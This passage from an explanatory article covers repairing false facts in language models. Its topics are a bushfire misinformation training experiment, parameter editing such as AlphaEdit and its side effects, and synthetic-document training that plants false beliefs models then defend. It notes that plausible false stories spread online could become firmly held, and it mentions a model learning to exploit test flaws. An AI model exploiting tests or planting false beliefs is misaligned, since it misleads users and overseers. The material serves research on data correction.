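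Tian and Rizoiu used a real case to compare three treatments of the same false text. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that 183 arsonists had been arrested in New South Wales. Police said that 183 people had faced legal action, which included cautions, and that 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers trained a small model on the false posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text in their place, which resembles filtering. Each treatment used the same number of tokens and three seeds. The 100 false passages made up 1.76% of the training text. All the models also trained on some accurate passages about the police action.

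After training, each model answered 12 questions, most of them general requests such as writing a briefing about the fires. In a separate test, each model gave the number of people charged, and a fixed rule checked whether that number was above a threshold of 50 or 100. The true figure is 24, so "above" was always wrong.

| Training text | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of charges | Wrong threshold decisions |
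|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 68 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 48 of 96 |

Removing the posts prevented almost all the claims about arson arrests. Correcting them did about as well on that measure and led to clearly better decisions, probably because models trained on neutral text had to guess the number and often gave 133. Correction taught the models that people had been charged, but not how many. Half of their decisions were still wrong, and none of the models reported 24 at the end of training.

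The comparison is small, since its 96 decisions come from only 48 replies, each checked against both thresholds. The number of arson claims after false training also varied across the three seeds, from 2 to 8 out of 12. Still, it is a rare test of leaving, replacing and correcting the same false passages under equal conditions.

### The wording and the number

The false posts contained two errors, the number and the claim that people had been arrested for arson. To separate them, the researchers wrote four sets of passages, one for each combination of number (24 or 183) and wording (the correct wording about charges or "arrests for arson").

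The wording alone determined whether the models claimed there had been arson arrests. Models trained on the arrest wording made the claim in 7 of 12 answers when the number in the passages was 24 and in 8 of 12 when it was 183. Models trained on the correct wording never made it. Models trained on passages with 183 repeated that number in 5 of 12 answers, whichever wording the passages used.

An editor who changed only "183" to "24" would therefore leave the more misleading part of the posts in place. One model trained on passages edited this way wrote that "24 people" had been "arrested for arson", which has the right number but the wrong event. None of the models trained on the arrest wording described the 24 people as charged, while those trained on the correct wording did so in at least half of their answers.

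Searching a model's answers for the old number would not reveal this. In the main bushfire experiment, only 7 of the 15 answers that claimed arson arrests gave the figure 183. Others gave 13 or 133. The exact number also appeared less often as training continued, falling from 22 of 48 replies to 3, while wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 of 96. Anyone testing a repaired figure should therefore ask the model what happened, who did it and what follows from it, as well as how many.

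### Repairing a finished model

Pretraining a model again to fix a few facts is usually too expensive, so developers can try to change the finished model instead. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), the usual standard for removing the influence of bad examples is that the changed model should resemble one trained from scratch without them, but cost much less to produce. Leaving the false text out of later training doesn't achieve this. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, models gave false capitals on 121 of 165 prompts before further training on unrelated facts, and on 146 afterwards.

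One approach is to edit the model's parameters directly. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, explain how this works. Part of the model behaves like a lookup table. A list of numbers *k*, the key, represents the subject, and multiplying it by a matrix *W* gives another list that represents what the model knows about it. To replace that with a new value *v*, the editing program adds this to the matrix:

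Δ = (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W* + Δ by *k* now gives exactly *v*. But the output for another subject, with key *m*, also changes, by (*v* − *Wk*) times (*k*ᵀ*m*)/(*k*ᵀ*k*). If *k* is (1, 0) and *m* is (0.6, 0.8), 60% of the change carries over to the other subject. AlphaEdit, a widely used method, reduces such side effects by allowing only changes that leave the outputs the same for the keys of a sample of facts to preserve.

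AlphaEdit does well on the usual tests. After 2,000 edits to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the model preferred the new answer in 99% of cases, but the score for leaving neighbouring facts alone fell from 89% to 69%. Performance was stable up to about 3,000 edits and began to decline after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also made models worse at refusing unsafe requests.

The usual tests are also too easy. Many of them feed the model the correct answer one token at a time, ask it to predict only the next token, and cut off its response where the correct answer would end. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let models answer questions without these aids. Average success was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports, and it fell to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that edited models often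 fail when a question contains a negation, which suggests that they have learned to produce certain words when a subject is mentioned rather than learned a fact about it.

Edits can damage abilities that neither these tests nor a broad benchmark would cover. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to a Qwen model and then asked it about unedited facts, supplying documents that contradicted one another. With one cautious editing method, the model's MMLU score was unchanged, but its accuracy with these documents fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. With some other combinations of model and method, MMLU accuracy fell to chance even though every edit still passed its own test.

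Later fine-tuning can also undo edits. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) found that the edits' success rate usually declined after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, in the worst case from 93.2% to 50.5%. A company that builds a product on an edited model would need to test the edits again after its own training.

Newer methods may do less damage. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports stable results on six general tests. Its measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text rose only slightly, from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. But these measures are broad, and Anand's experiment shows why such a method also needs a test of how the model weighs evidence.

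### How deeply a model holds a changed fact

Developers can also change what a model knows by training it on new documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues compared this method with AlphaEdit and with stating the new fact in the prompt. They used 24 false facts. The model wouldn't normally give those answers, so it was easy to tell whether a method had worked. For the document training, another model wrote about 40,000 varied texts consistent with each fact, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the mixture.

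Researchers measured "belief depth" by checking whether the model used a false fact in other tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the fact resembled its activity for true statements. One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Without mentioning the temperature, the researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs.

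AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. A persuasive prompt worked well on the indirect tasks, but the model often gave up the false fact when another model argued against it. Models trained on documents used the false facts in their work and usually defended them, even after a warning that began "You were just finetuned on something false". Longer reasoning made little difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* likewise found that facts taught through ordinary document training withstood a challenge better than facts taught through its own method, which trains a model to accept facts from a prompt.

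Document training worked less well on facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A program that searched the model's internal activity for a difference between true and false statements could also detect most of the planted facts, but not the most plausible ones, such as invented recent events.

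This supports the case for repairing knowledge through documents, since true corrections should fit the rest of what a model knows better than these falsehoods did. It also means a plausible false story spread across many web pages could become just as firmly established. In both cases, training on many kinds of document worked better than training on paraphrases of one description.

Changing what a model knows may not change how it behaves. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described exploiting flaws in a test as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to prevent wider misconduct after the model learned to exploit such flaws, but they didn't. Slocum and colleagues also caution that they tested separate facts, not values or larger systems of belief, so their results can't show whether added moral context would be equally durable.

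A developer who must immediately stop a model from repeating a harmful claim, such as the false report about the nurse, may have to repair the finished model or check its output. The developer should also correct the corpus, or the next model trained on it will learn the claim again and need the same repair.

### What to record

Other people can judge a repair, or undo it, only if they know exactly what the editor did. For the invented Halvern pamphlet, a record might look like this:

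| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | Company anniversary pamphlet, first sentence |
| Original text | "ended in March 1887" |
| Change | "ended in March 1878" |
| Evidence | Burial register for March 1878, with a saved scan |
| Tool | Name and exact version of the checking model, its prompt, and the person who approved the change |
| Date | 5 December 2026 |

The saved scan matters because sources disappear. When Tian and Rizoiu looked for the police statement behind their bushfire study, the original page was unavailable, so they relied on a copy that a news site had published. They also didn't record the exact versions of the starting models in some of the capital experiments, so nobody can be certain of reproducing those runs exactly. It's also unclear which model the bushfire study used, since the main text names Qwen3.5 and an appendix names Qwen2.5-1.5B.

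Recording which tool made each change lets an editor undo a whole group of changes. If an editor learns that one version of a checker confused the two Jonathan Brownings, they can search the records for every change that version made, restore the original passages, and check them again. The records should also identify which version of the corpus each model was trained on, so that a developer can tell which models were trained on the mistake.

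Editors should keep these records where a later pipeline won't collect the original text again. Keeping the full text of the false report about the nurse could conflict with a duty to erase personal data. In that case, the record could give only the page's location, the reason for the change and the date.
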